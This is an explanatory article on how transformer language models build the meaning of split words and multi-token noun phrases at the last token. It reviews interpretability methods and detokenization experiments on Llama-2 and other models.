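# How language models combine a multi-token noun phrase at the position of its head noun

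## What it means for a noun's position to hold the whole phrase

Language models split text into tokens and keep a separate vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. The phrase "red car" therefore enters the model as two vectors, one for "red" and one for "car". Researchers have found signs that the early layers copy information about "red" into the vector for "car", so that later layers can use the whole phrase from one place. They report related effects for long words split into several tokens (detokenization) and for names, where the last token's vector gains facts about the person or thing (subject enrichment). However, saying that the noun's vector "holds" the phrase can mean several things, and some can be true while others are false.

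### How a vector changes from layer to layer

A token is a whole word or a piece of one. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, give the example of "Pietro Mennea", a name that becomes the four tokens "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". A token's place in the input is its position. At position i the model first looks up a fixed vector for the token, x(i, 0), and every layer l then adds two things to it:

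x(i, l) = x(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here a(i, l) is the output of the layer's attention block, and m(i, l) is the output of its MLP, a small feed-forward network. Researchers call the running total at one position the residual stream. Since the blocks only add to it, a layer can remove something only by adding its negative. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

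The MLP at "car" takes only the vector at "car" as its input. Attention is different. An attention block consists of several heads, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at position i as a weighted sum over all positions j up to and including i. Leaving out a normalisation step, it is:

head(i) = Σ α(i, j) · x(j, l−1) · W, for j ≤ i

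The weights α(i, j) add up to one, and the head computes them afresh for each input by comparing the vector at i with the vector at j. W is a matrix that stays fixed after training. If a head at "car" gives "red" a weight of 0.8, it multiplies the vector at "red" by 0.8 and by W, then adds the result to the vector at "car". Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions, as Geva and colleagues note, so information about "red" can reach "car" only through attention. Once it is there, the MLP at "car" can still matter a great deal, because it is non-linear and can respond to "red" and "car" together differently from how it responds to each alone.

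### Why the last position, and why it is not always the noun

The condition j ≤ i in that sum is the causal mask. Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling*, write this mask as a square matrix with zeros on and below the diagonal and minus infinity above it. The model adds the matrix to the raw attention scores before turning them into weights, so a score of minus infinity becomes a weight of exactly zero. In "the red car", the position of "the" can attend only to itself, "red" can attend to "the" and itself, and "car" can attend to all three. Only the last position in the phrase can attend to all of it, which is why Geva and colleagues look for a name's meaning at its last token. Words after the phrase can also attend to all of it, but the last position is the earliest one where the model can combine the parts.

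A causal language model computes the vector at each position using only that token and the ones before it. Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) point out in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* that two sentences with the same opening must therefore get identical vectors for that opening. The vectors for "She loves summer" are the same whether the sentence continues with "but dislikes the heat" or "for the warm evenings". Their remedy is to give the model the sentence twice, so that tokens in the second copy can draw on the whole of the first. Kukić and colleagues use the same method to improve the labelling of individual words.

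The attention mask allows the last position to hold information from everything before it, but that position may hold little of it. Springer and colleagues found that the last-token vectors of whole sentences were fragile. A similarity test that had worked before failed when one random token was added at the end.

The head noun determines what kind of thing a phrase names, and modifiers narrow down that kind. In English, it is easy to confuse the head noun with the last position in the phrase. Lauer (1995), in *Designing Statistical Language Learners*, observes that the head of an English noun compound is almost always the rightmost noun, with exceptions such as "attorney general". Other constructions and languages often put the modifier after the head.

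| Phrase | Head noun | Last position | Can the head's vector contain the modifier? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| red car | car | car | Yes |
| attorney general | attorney | general | No |
| car with red doors | car | doors | No |
| voiture rouge (French for "red car") | voiture | rouge | No |

The vector at "car" is the same in "car with red doors" and "car with blue doors" at every layer. In the French phrase "voiture rouge", a model can combine the two words at the adjective or a later token, but never at the noun. A model could therefore treat English and French alike if it combined each phrase at its last token, but combining at the head noun would not work for "voiture rouge" at all. Experiments on English adjective-noun pairs such as "red car" cannot distinguish these two methods, because the head noun comes last.

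### Keeping red with the cube

Where a model stores "red" matters most when a text mentions several things. Take "a red cube and a blue sphere", and suppose the model kept one list of features for the whole text by adding up a vector for each:

red + cube + blue + sphere

Addition ignores order, so the word vectors in "a red cube and a blue sphere" have the same sum as those in "a blue cube and a red sphere". *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) calls this the superposition catastrophe and gives the example of a red apple and a green pear, which can't be told apart from a green apple and a red pear. Storing each object's color at a separate position avoids the problem. If the vector at "cube" contains red and the vector at "sphere" contains blue, their positions show which color belongs to which object.

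Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measure the difference in bits. They write F for the list of features in a scene, O for the list of objects, and Z for the model's representation. The information that Z carries about the objects is I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z), the amount by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about O. Subtracting I(F; Z), the information about features, leaves only the information about which features belong together. Suppose there are two equally likely scenes, one with a red cube and a blue sphere and the other with a blue cube and a red sphere. Both contain the same four features, so F doesn't distinguish them, while O has one bit of entropy. A vector at "cube" that contains the right colour carries that whole bit, while the summed list carries none of it.

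An ordinary sum of vectors at "cube" is enough to represent "red cube". In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) contrast x + y, which treats two vectors as an unordered pair, with Ax + By, where two different fixed matrices A and B record each vector's role. They draw an inexact parallel to attention, where a layer that copies each previous token into the current one would turn the vector t(i) into t(i) + A·t(i−1). "Red" would then be represented differently as a copied neighbour than as the current word.

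Representing a whole scene in one vector is harder than representing one noun phrase. The model CLIP turns an image into one vector and a caption into another, then scores how well they match. Earlier research concluded that CLIP often treats a caption as an unordered collection of words. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) tests whether CLIP links colours to the right shapes by using captions with swapped colours, such as "blue cube and red sphere" for a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere.

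Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) found in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* that CLIP's vectors nonetheless contain the pairings. They estimated a vector for each object ("red cube", not "red") by averaging the vectors of all the scenes that contain it, then added two such vectors to rebuild the vector of a two-object scene. For captions, the sums accounted for 90 per cent of the variance, or 92 per cent when the averages took account of the object's place in the caption. A single vector can therefore record which object is red. But if the vector for "red cube" were exactly the sum of vectors for "red" and "cube", swapping the colours of the two objects would leave the scene's total unchanged, so the vector must also contain something that depends on the combination. Among small transformers that Uselis and colleagues trained from scratch, those that handled unseen combinations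 had learned to combine colour and shape multiplicatively. A model that stores "red" at the position of "cube" does not need such an interaction to record which object is red.

Vision transformers keep a vector for each patch of an image and a summary token for the whole image. Huang and colleagues found that in scenes with several objects, the summary token held less than half of the binding information, while the patch vectors together held almost all of it. Images have no head nouns, and a summary token has a different job from a noun's position, so for language the result only suggests that one vector may lose pairings that the full set preserves.

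A model could also bind words at different positions without copying "red" into "cube". Wattenberg and Viégas describe a mechanism, from work by Feng and Steinhardt, in which the vectors of two related tokens contain matching identifiers, much as two records in a database share a key. The colour could then stay at "red", and the model could use the identifier to look it up later. Correct answers to every question about cubes and spheres are therefore not enough to show that the colour moved.

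### Four claims to keep apart

Arrival is the claim that the vector at "car" contains information about "red". A classifier would support this claim if it could tell red cars from blue ones using only that vector, and could also identify the colour for nouns outside its training data. If several methods failed to recover the colour at any layer, that would count against the claim. The choice of nouns matters because a classifier can get "red fire engine" right just by learning that fire engines are usually red.

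The model uses the colour stored at "car" if later computation reads "red" from that position. Consider the prompt "Tom has a red car. The colour of Tom's car is". One can run it again with "blue" in place of "red", take the vector at the first "car" from a middle layer, and put it into the original run at the same position. If the answer switches to "blue", the model is using the colour stored there. If the answer stays "red" and changes only when the vector at "red" changes, the model is not using the copy at "car".

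Composition requires the vector to be more than a sum of contributions from the phrase's parts. If it were a pure sum, replacing "red" with "blue" would shift the vector by the same amount for every noun, which one can check.

v(red car) − v(blue car) = v(red cube) − v(blue cube)

Systematic departures from this equation would be evidence for composition if they also affect the model's answers. If the equation holds closely and the model behaves the same when the sum replaces the real vector, there is little evidence for composition. Colours are a mild test compared with a phrase like "fake gun", because a fake gun is not a gun, and a sum of "fake" and "gun" may well fail to represent that.

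Sufficiency means that from some layer onwards the model no longer needs the other positions of the phrase. Researchers can test this by stopping every later position from reading "red" after that layer. Unchanged answers would support sufficiency, while a fall in accuracy would show that the model was still reading "red" directly.

Later layers can use information at "car" only if it has arrived there, but information can also arrive and go unused. If a model reads the colour at both "car" and "red", the information at "car" is used but not sufficient. A plain sum at "car" could satisfy arrival, use and sufficiency without composition.

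### What each tool can test

A probe is a simple classifier, often a linear one, that researchers train to read a property such as colour off a vector. It tests whether the property has reached the noun's position, but it does not establish that the model uses the property there, because it only finds a correlation. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that a probe may detect a different property from the intended one. Probes can also score highly on a random baseline model. In the caption experiment of Uselis and colleagues, a probe identified objects from such a model's rebuilt vectors with an accuracy of 0.82, against 0.99 for CLIP and a chance level of 1 in 400.

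The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to a vector from an earlier layer and lists the tokens that score highest. If "red" appears near the top of the list at the position of "car", that is evidence that information about "red" has reached that position. If "red" doesn't appear, that is much weaker evidence that the information is missing, because the lens can miss information that is not yet in the form of a next-token prediction.

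*Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) explains Patchscopes, a method that uses the model to describe a vector in words. Researchers copy the vector from its original run over a placeholder in a second prompt that invites a description, and the model continues the text. If the vector comes from the position of "car" and the model describes a red car, this shows that information about "red" has reached that position. Because the second prompt contains no other part of the phrase, the description also gives some evidence that the vector is sufficient without the other words. A failure is harder to interpret because the outcome depends on the layers and the prompt. For example, Patchscopes beat probes in early layers on seven of eight tasks, but probes did better in some later layers on four of the eight.

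Activation patching copies an internal vector from one run into another and measures how the output changes, as in the example of Tom's car. Mueller and colleagues define the general quantity, the indirect effect, as the difference in some output measure between a normal run and a run with one internal value changed. Patching only the vector at "car" tests whether the model uses the information there. If the patch changes the answer as completely as changing the word "red" in the input would, that is evidence that the vector at "car" is sufficient to carry the effect of "red". To test composition, one can patch in the best-fitting sum of the parts and see whether the model behaves differently.

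Ablation replaces a vector, or the output of a block, with zeros or with an average over many inputs. Ablating the vector at "car" tests whether the model uses the information there, and ablating the one at "red" in later layers tests whether the vector at "car" is enough without it. Ablating attention blocks or MLPs at "car" shows which of them supplied the information. Ablation, especially with zeros, can put the model into a state that never occurs in normal operation, so some of the damage may be unrelated to the phrase.

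Attention knockout, introduced by Geva and colleagues, stops one position from attending to another by setting the relevant entry of the attention mask to minus infinity. They applied it to nine of GPT-2's 48 layers at a time, and to five of GPT-J's 28. Blocking "car" from attending to "red" tests whether the colour reaches the noun's position. Blocking later positions from attending to "car" tests whether they use what is stored there, and blocking them from attending to "red" tests whether the noun's position is enough on its own. This last test is conclusive only if the block covers all later positions, because if it covers only the final one, a word in between can still pick up the colour from "red" and pass it on.

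## Words of several tokens: reading the whole word from its last piece

A single word that the tokenizer has cut into pieces is a simpler case than "red car", because the pieces often mean little on their own. Interest in such words began when researchers found neurons, the units inside an MLP, that fired on the last token of a word, such as "ing" when it followed "Trend". These neurons were in the early layers, and the researchers suggested that those layers turn tokens back into words. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behaviour in Pythia models, using 21 two-word terms such as "social security". They searched for neurons that fire on "security" after "social", but not on either word in other combinations. Many neurons passed that test almost perfectly, but in a wider range of text they also fired on unrelated phrases. Adding up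 the activity of three of them still picked out "social security" with almost no errors. Such a neuron is evidence that information about "social" has reached the position of "security", and its response is more than a sum of responses to the two words, but this doesn't show whether any later computation depends on it.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) studied the whole vector at a word's last token rather than neurons. Most of their figures come from Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers. They saw similar curves in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B.

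### Real words and shuffled ones

Their first experiment tested only whether the last token's vector differs between real words and invented ones. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens from a corpus of books and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens. They kept pieces that usually start or end a word in those positions, so both groups had roughly the same pieces in the same places. A nearest-neighbour classifier then labelled each test vector according to the four closest vectors in its training set.

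Accuracy was close to chance in the first few layers, rose between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89 per cent in layer 13. The classifier made fairly understandable mistakes, rejecting rare words such as "Unitarianism" and accepting made-up ones such as "nonwith".

For words of three or more tokens, Kaplan and colleagues also ran the test on the second-last token, which in "un|h|appiness" is "h". Accuracy there was only 61 per cent. A classifier could score well without using the completed word, for example if the shuffling had left the nonwords with rarer pieces, but such clues should also be present at "h". Because "h" can't attend to "appiness", its vector can't reflect whether the full sequence forms a word. The lower accuracy at "h" therefore suggests that most of the signal depends on the complete sequence.

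This is evidence that information from the earlier tokens reaches the last one, since "appiness" can end either a word or a nonword. It is weaker evidence that the model recognises words as such, because the last token of a shuffled nonword is also an unlikely continuation of the tokens before it, and the vector might reflect only that.

The experiment also provides little evidence about composition. If the vector were a plain sum of contributions from the pieces, any linear score would have about the same average for words and nonwords, because the two groups share their pieces. But the experiment used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which isn't linear and could detect particular combinations of pieces even in a plain sum.

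### Split words and misspelt words

The next experiments tested which word the vector represents. Kaplan and colleagues took words that normally form a single token and cut them at random into two to five pieces, so that "cats" might become "ca" and "ts". Because the single token "cats" has its own input vector, they could check whether the vector at "ts" comes to resemble that input vector.

They used a variant of the logit lens that compares a vector with the model's input vectors instead of the output matrix, because they wanted to identify the current word rather than the next one. A word counted as retrieved only if its vector was the closest in the vocabulary.

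Retrieval became common at layer 8, peaked at more than 80 per cent in layer 15, and then declined, possibly because the model was by then computing its next-token prediction. The match succeeded in at least one layer for 93.2 per cent of the words.

Typos also break a word into unfamiliar pieces. With one letter missing, "development" becomes "develoment", which the tokenizer cuts into "de", "vel" and "oment". The vector at the last piece was closest to the correctly spelt word in about 40 per cent of cases at the best layer, and in 66 per cent of cases in at least one layer.

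These results are much stronger evidence of arrival than the nonword test, because they identify a particular word, and "ts" could end many words other than "cats". The typos also hint at composition, since the pieces don't spell the word that the vector resembles, but a suitable sum of the pieces might happen to land near that word too. Neither test examines use, because both only read the vector.

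### Recovering "unhappiness" from one vector

Many longer words have no token of their own, so they have no stored vector to compare with. Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes for these words.

The tokenizer cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Before the first layer, the vector at "appiness" is the one that this token has in every word. In the following layers, attention can add information from "un" and "h". The researchers take the vector at "appiness" after, say, layer 5 and start a new run with this prompt:

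Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)

They put the stored vector in place of X. The new prompt contains neither "un" nor "h", so if the model continues with "un", "h" and "appiness", it must have recovered the first two pieces and their order using that vector.

Retrieving the whole word from the vector at its last token worked for 64 per cent of multi-token words in layers 5 to 7. Retrieval rose sharply only around layer 3 or 4. A model could sometimes guess a word from its ending, but those guesses should also succeed with vectors from the first layers. So for many words, the later vectors contain information about the beginning that the last token alone does not provide.

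For 22.6 per cent of the words, the model could not repeat the word from any layer's vector. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these words may be missing from what they call the model's inner lexicon, a store of known words larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. But the failures could also come from the choice of prompt, or from giving the model a middle-layer vector unlike its usual input.

The successes support arrival and a limited form of sufficiency, because the model could spell out the word from that one vector. They don't rule out that the model also uses the vectors at "un" and "h" in ordinary text. Kaplan and colleagues also fed in each word without a surrounding sentence.

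### How the word might get there

Kaplan and colleagues propose that attention first gathers the earlier pieces of the word at its last token, and that the MLPs there then retrieve the whole word.

To test the first step, they measured the attention from the second token to the first in 5,571 two-token words, each in its original context. For comparison, they measured the attention from single-token words to the token before them. The attention weights were high in the first two or three layers and then fell by up to 90 per cent. They were significantly higher for two-token words than for single-token words in layers 1 and 2, significantly lower from layer 3 to layer 17, and higher again in a few of the last 15 layers.

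This timing fits a process that collects the word's pieces early. However, an attention weight measures how much one position draws on another, not what information moves. The later fall in attention also does not show that the last token is sufficient on its own, because it concerns only attention from that token, and words later in the sentence could still attend to the first piece.

For the second step, they applied their logit lens to the output of each MLP instead of the running total. In the experiment with typos, at least one MLP output matched the correct word in 70 per cent of cases (the paper's introduction gives a figure of 85 per cent of words). This match typically came a few layers before the running total matched, which suggests that the MLPs help to produce the word's representation.

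Kaplan and colleagues tested this more directly with an ablation experiment. They split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", found the MLP outputs at "ing" that matched "eating", and set them to zero. This affected only about 5 per cent of layers, or one or two of the 32, but cut retrieval of the whole word from 85 per cent to 18 per cent. Removing the same number of MLP outputs at random had little or no effect. Part of this result follows from the design, because the researchers removed the outputs that pointed towards "eating" and then checked whether the total still did.

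A test with capital cities avoids that problem because it measures the model's answers. The prompt was "The capital of [COUNTRY] is", with the country's name artificially split into two tokens:

| Condition | Correct capitals |
| --- | --- |
| Name left as one token | 95% |
| Name split in two | 88% |
| Split, with random MLP outputs removed | 74% |
| Split, with the outputs that matched the country's name removed | 41% |

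The gap between 74 and 41 per cent is the best evidence among these experiments that the model uses the whole-word representation. The answer depends heavily on what a few MLPs add at the last token of the name. But the MLPs at that position also add facts about the thing named, and an output that resembles "France" might also contain information about Paris. Some of the drop could therefore come from removing those facts rather than the word itself.

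Kaplan and colleagues interpret the MLP results as retrieval from a stored lexicon. Busigin and Pinter (2026) dispute this interpretation in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, based on experiments in which they scaled an MLP's output up and down. Kaplan and colleagues also suggest that the retrieved word may replace its pieces in the vector, which would fit separate findings on token erasure.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, tested whether three models use recovered words when given more extreme input: multiple-choice questions split into single characters, without word boundaries. At the best layer for each test, between 51 and 97 per cent of the original tokens were among the top five matches at some position in the text. The researchers then removed the component along each original token's output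 vector from the vectors at that token's characters, from a chosen layer to the end of the model. Accuracy dropped substantially when the removal started in the layers where the words first became readable, but changed little when it started late. Blocking attention between characters of the same token in the first five layers made the words harder to recover.

So the models seem to use the words they rebuild. The experiment altered the vectors at every character of the word, so it doesn't show that the models use the last position in particular. Starting at an earlier layer also meant altering more layers in total. The amount a model recovers doesn't predict how much accuracy it loses on character input. Llama-3.2-3B recovered more of the tokens than Qwen2.5-7B in all four tests, but it lost 31 to 36 percentage points, while Qwen lost 2 to 9.

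### Adding the rebuilt words to the vocabulary

If one vector can represent a whole word, a model could take that vector as input and skip the separate pieces. Kaplan and colleagues tried this by giving Llama-2-7B new tokens. For each word they found the earliest layer l from which Patchscopes could recover it, and took the last token's vector r from that layer. A vector from inside the model isn't in the same form as an input vector, so they had to convert it. Leaving out a rescaling step, the new input vector e is:

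ê = T(l) · r

e = ê + W · ê

T(l) is a matrix that preserves lengths and angles. The researchers fitted it on the model's existing tokens, whose vectors they knew both at layer l and at the input. W is a small correction shared by all the new words. They trained it briefly and left the rest of the model unchanged. They made an output vector in the same way so the model could also predict the whole word in one step. Kaplan and colleagues call the method finetuning-free, which is accurate for the model's original weights but not for W.

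As a baseline, they ran the same procedure starting from the average of the pieces' own input and output vectors. The last three columns show how often each version predicted the next token correctly, over all tokens in the text:

| Text | Words added, of those tried | Reduction in tokens | Original model | Fused vectors | Averaged pieces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English Wikipedia | 10,100 of 14,100 | 10.5% | 52.2% | 51.9% | 47.3% |
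| Biomedical abstracts | 5,400 of 9,500 | 13.5% | 51.7% | 51.1% | 47.9% |
| Arabic Wikipedia | 700 of 4,400 | 14.5% | 53.5% | 53.2% | 21.1% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed with the fused vectors, even though the model no longer received the separate pieces of those words. This is better evidence for sufficiency than the repetition test, because the model had to continue real text. The result covers only words that had already passed the Patchscopes test, which in Arabic was about one in six. Accuracy also fell when the next word was one of the new words. In English Wikipedia, the original model predicted the first piece of such a word 32.2 per cent of the time, while the expanded model predicted either that piece or the new token 28.4 per cent of the time.

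The fused vectors did clearly better than the averaged pieces, so they contain something that a simple average lacks. But an average treats all pieces alike and ignores their order. A sum that transformed the first piece differently from the last might have done much better, so the result does not rule out every additive account of composition.

Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, applied the method to 14 languages, mainly with the model Qwen3-30B-A3B. The method is most needed for languages in non-Latin scripts. Odia, for example, takes about ten times as many tokens as English for the same content. Unlike Kaplan and colleagues, they trained the new input and output vectors further after creating them. On topic classification and reading comprehension, starting from fused vectors beat the alternatives in most of the languages with non-Latin scripts,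 in several by around 20 points. In languages with Latin script, averaging the pieces' vectors worked best, so the advantage in the English Wikipedia test looks less general. Fused vectors also did poorly in languages that the model doesn't officially support, perhaps because its internal vectors for those words are weaker.

Mehta and colleagues also found that models often build a word in stages, with each partial word becoming readable at its own last token before the whole word does. The tokenizer cuts "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". Patchscopes could recover "Lay" from the position of "ay" after the first layer, and the full name from the position of "la" at the fifth. Their extended method, FragMend, adds these partial words to the vocabulary as well as whole words, which gave two to three times as many new tokens from only 1,000 training sequences. For Gujarati, Hindi and Serbian,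 it shortened the input more than adding whole words alone did, and was no less accurate.

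## Split words: what attention sends and what the MLP does with it

Kaplan and colleagues' experiments did not cleanly separate the effects of attention from those of the MLPs, whose input includes what attention has already added. Busigin and Pinter separate the two by pairing words that share a token, then copying the output of a single block from one word's run into the other's. Most of their results come from Llama-2-7B. They number its 32 layers from zero, so layer 1 is the second layer and layer 30 is the second to last.

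### Scoring a rebuilt word

Like Kaplan and colleagues, Busigin and Pinter split single-token words into pieces, so that "poor" becomes "po" and "or". They run the model once on the single token and once on the two pieces, without a surrounding sentence. Canonicity is the cosine similarity between the vector at the last piece and the vector at the single token, both taken after layer 30. It is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular, so a canonicity near 1 means that the model produces almost the same vector from the pieces as from the whole word.

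Splits with higher canonicity scores were also more likely to give the same top prediction for the next token as the whole word. The prediction was the same for 78 per cent of splits in the highest fifth by canonicity, but for only 24 per cent in the lowest fifth. The model can succeed with one split of a word and fail with another. After "ad|vanced" it predicts continuations such as "technology", but after "advance|d" it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started the word "draft" or "diet".

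To find out which block carries the difference between two words, Busigin and Pinter use activation patching. They run "err|or", replace one block's output at "or" with the output from the run on "po|or", and let the model finish. Then they compare the layer 30 vector with the one for the single token "poor". Without a patch, the average similarity to the other word is about 0.43. The successful split of that other word scores about 0.95. They report the share of this gap that a patch closes:

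gap closed = (similarity after the patch − 0.43) / (0.95 − 0.43)

A patch that raises the similarity to 0.69 closes half the gap, since 0.26 / 0.52 = 0.5. A patch that closed 100 per cent of the gap would make "err|or" resemble "poor" as closely as "po|or" does.

### Pairs that share a token

Each pair contains one split word that the model rebuilds well and one it rebuilds badly. "Po|or" has a canonicity of 0.91 and "err|or" only 0.48, although both end in the same token. The vector at "or" starts out identical in the two runs and can't differ until attention brings in information from "po" or "err". Patching these pairs therefore shows where that information arrives.

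Other pairs share their first token, such as "fo|lder" (0.94) and "fo|od" (0.51). The vector at "fo" is the same in both words at every layer, so attention has the same information to copy from it, and the difference must come from "lder" and "od". The second token could still affect how strongly a head attends to "fo", so Busigin and Pinter measured how much attention's output varied. In layer 1, the outputs at the second token had an average similarity of 0.95 within a pair, compared with 0.74 for words with different first tokens.

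They built more than 6,000 pairs of each kind and patched one block at a time at the second token:

| Example pair | Shared token | Gap closed by layer 1 attention | Gap closed by the most effective MLP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| poor, error | last | 53% | 28% (layer 2) |
| folder, food | first | 1% | 53% (layer 1) |

For pairs like "poor" and "error", patching before layer 1 had no effect, and patching attention blocks after layer 1 had little, so a single attention block delivers much of the information about the first piece. For pairs like "folder" and "food", copying attention's output from one word to the other made little difference in either direction. Copying it from the failed word into the successful one lowered the similarity only from 0.94 to 0.92.

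Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention transmits a signal from the first piece, and the MLP then composes it with the last piece. The evidence for the attention stage is strong. The evidence that the MLP combines the pieces is weaker, because its output at "lder" also contains information about "lder" alone, which the run on "fo|od" lacks. Patching in that output could therefore help even if the MLP had ignored "fo". As a control, the researchers patched in outputs from unrelated words, which closed only 12 per cent of the gap, but unrelated words usually lack "lder" too. Outputs from another word ending in "lder", such as "holder", would have been a better control.

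Setting the layer 1 MLP's output to zero at the last piece lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, and removing the layer 0 MLP's output lowered it by a similar amount. After layer 3, removing any one MLP had little effect. Early MLPs clearly contribute, but 0.78 is still above the average of 0.65 for the worst fifth of splits, so the rest of the model can partly make up for the loss of one of them.

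The patches also changed the model's predictions:

| Most likely next token matches the whole word's | Failed split | Random patch | Patch from the partner | Successful split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention, shared last token | 3.5% | 3.9% | 27.6% | 60.4% |
| MLP, shared first token | 1.9% | 2.9% | 26.8% | 64.0% |

This is evidence that the model uses the information at the last piece. In these runs, however, the last piece is also the end of the input, so the model makes its prediction from that position. The experiment doesn't test whether the model also retrieves the rebuilt word from there when it processes later words.

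### What the heads copy

Three attention heads in layer 1 account for most of the effect. Patching head 27 alone closed 17 per cent of the gap, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closed 7 per cent. Patching all three closed 39 per cent, more than those two figures combined, so the heads seem to work together. The content they copy from the first piece matters, but changing only how strongly they attend to it had a negligible effect.

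Busigin and Pinter then tested whether the copied content already resembles the finished word by comparing what the three heads add at the last piece with the whole word's input vector. The average similarity was 0.053, against −0.01 for the other heads. Two random directions in Llama-2-7B's 4,096-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, above or below zero, so an average of 0.053 is probably not chance, but it is tiny. The strength of the heads' combined push towards the whole word correlated moderately with success, at 0.52.

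Even this small push can't be very specific to one word, because head 27 adds almost the same vector for "fo|lder" as for "fo|od". The average similarity within such pairs is 0.998. The head probably copies information about "fo", which points slightly towards many words that begin with "fo". The experiments support the idea that information about the first piece reaches the last one, but the completed word must form afterwards.

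### Heads that join the pieces of a word

Some attention heads seem to specialise in split words. According to Ferrando and colleagues, researchers found them first in translation models and later in language models. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) defines a subword merging head as one that carries information from earlier pieces of a word to later pieces, excluding heads that simply attend to the previous token. Some of these heads were among the most important in their layers for the later pieces of words, but unimportant for other tokens.

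Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, use the term "subjoiner heads" for attention heads that attend from the last piece of a split word to its earlier pieces. They compared 16-token inputs whose last four tokens formed a word with inputs whose last four did not. In Pythia 2.8B, head 5 of layer 2 attended from the last token to the earlier three only when the four formed a word, and it attended most strongly to the first of them. This shows where the head attends but not whether its output matters. Busigin and Pinter's patches provide evidence on that second question for Llama.

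A model's weights can reveal some of this preference before it processes any text. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, analysed the first attention layer of the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers. GPT-2 forms the input at position i by adding a vector e(i) for the token and a vector p(i) for the position. The raw attention score between two positions splits into six terms, of which two are, apart from a rescaling:

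token term = e(i) · M · e(j)

position term = p(i) · M · p(j)

M is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. Since the token term depends only on the two tokens, Kamoda and colleagues could compute it for "iens" against all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. In head 7, the two highest scores went to "sap" and "Al", which form "sapiens" and "Aliens" when joined to "iens". The position term and another term that depends only on position together give nearby tokens higher scores. So the head tends to attend to tokens that are both close and likely to form a word with the current token.

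The same head also matched "Jackson" with "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael", which are whole words. Kamoda and colleagues used AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, to measure how well each head's token term ranked pairs that are frequent in web text above less frequent ones. Head 7 scored 0.88, the best of the twelve. It therefore seems to respond in general to tokens that often appear next to each other, which would include some adjective-noun pairs.

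These scores, like attention weights, don't show what a head copies. Kamoda and colleagues also don't explain how the model would attend strongly to the previous token after "iens" but less strongly after a complete word, or where in the model this difference might arise.

### From "po|or" to "the cat"

Busigin and Pinter's most relevant experiment for noun phrases used two whole words instead of two pieces of one word. They built 1,000 two-word sequences and paired those that share their last word, such as "the cat" and "a cat". As before, they copied the output of layer 1's attention at the last word from one run into the other. These sequences have no single-token version, so they measured how far the patch moved the layer 30 vector at the last word towards its counterpart in the run that supplied the patch.

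For separate words, the patch closed 6.2 per cent of the gap, compared with 50.8 per cent for split words. Layer 1's attention also carries information between separate words, but its effect on split words is about eight times as large. This counts against the idea that layer 1 merges any two neighbouring words the way it merges "po" and "or". It also means that findings about split words may not apply to phrases.

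We can infer less from this result about "red car". "The" and "a" hardly change what "cat" means, so sending that distinction to the noun early may be of little use. "Red" adds a property that later text may depend on. The score is a proportion, so a small difference in meaning doesn't automatically produce a low score. But the difference between "the cat" and "a cat" by layer 30 may have more to do with the grammar of what comes next than with the cat, and the model could compute that in later layers. Busigin and Pinter report no separate figure for adjectives.

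Patching one attention block also can't rule out a gradual transfer. If information about "red" reached "car" in small amounts over six layers, patching any one block might close only a little of the gap, even though all the information had arrived by the end. Copying the noun's entire vector after each layer would have shown when the transfer was complete. Busigin and Pinter did that for split words but not for two-word sequences.

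The comparison also favours split words because the researchers selected those pairs for a large difference in canonicity, so they knew in advance that changing one token had a large effect. They describe no such selection for the two-word sequences. Selection alone probably can't explain the contrast between 6.2 and 50.8 per cent, but the eightfold ratio may not hold for adjectives, and how early an adjective reaches its noun would have to be measured separately.

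### Longer words and relays

Busigin and Pinter repeated the experiment with words cut into up to six pieces, such as "ant|ic|ipa|tion" and "part|ic|ipa|tion", which differ only in the first piece. This time they copied the whole vector at the last piece after each layer. The copy closed 80 per cent of the gap by layer 2 for two pieces, layer 5 for three and layer 6 for six, so each piece beyond the third added less than one layer on average.

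The distance between the pieces matters as well as their number. In three-piece words that differed only in the middle piece, the copy reached 80 per cent at layer 3 rather than layer 5.

This pattern suggests that information from the first piece travels partly through the middle pieces. To test this, Busigin and Pinter took a word that the model rebuilds well and replaced the vectors at its middle pieces with those from its failed partner. Both words have the same middle pieces, so any damage must come from information that those positions had gathered from the first piece. Replacing all the middle vectors at once at layer 2 reduced canonicity at the last piece by 9 per cent in three-piece words and 21 per cent in five-piece words.

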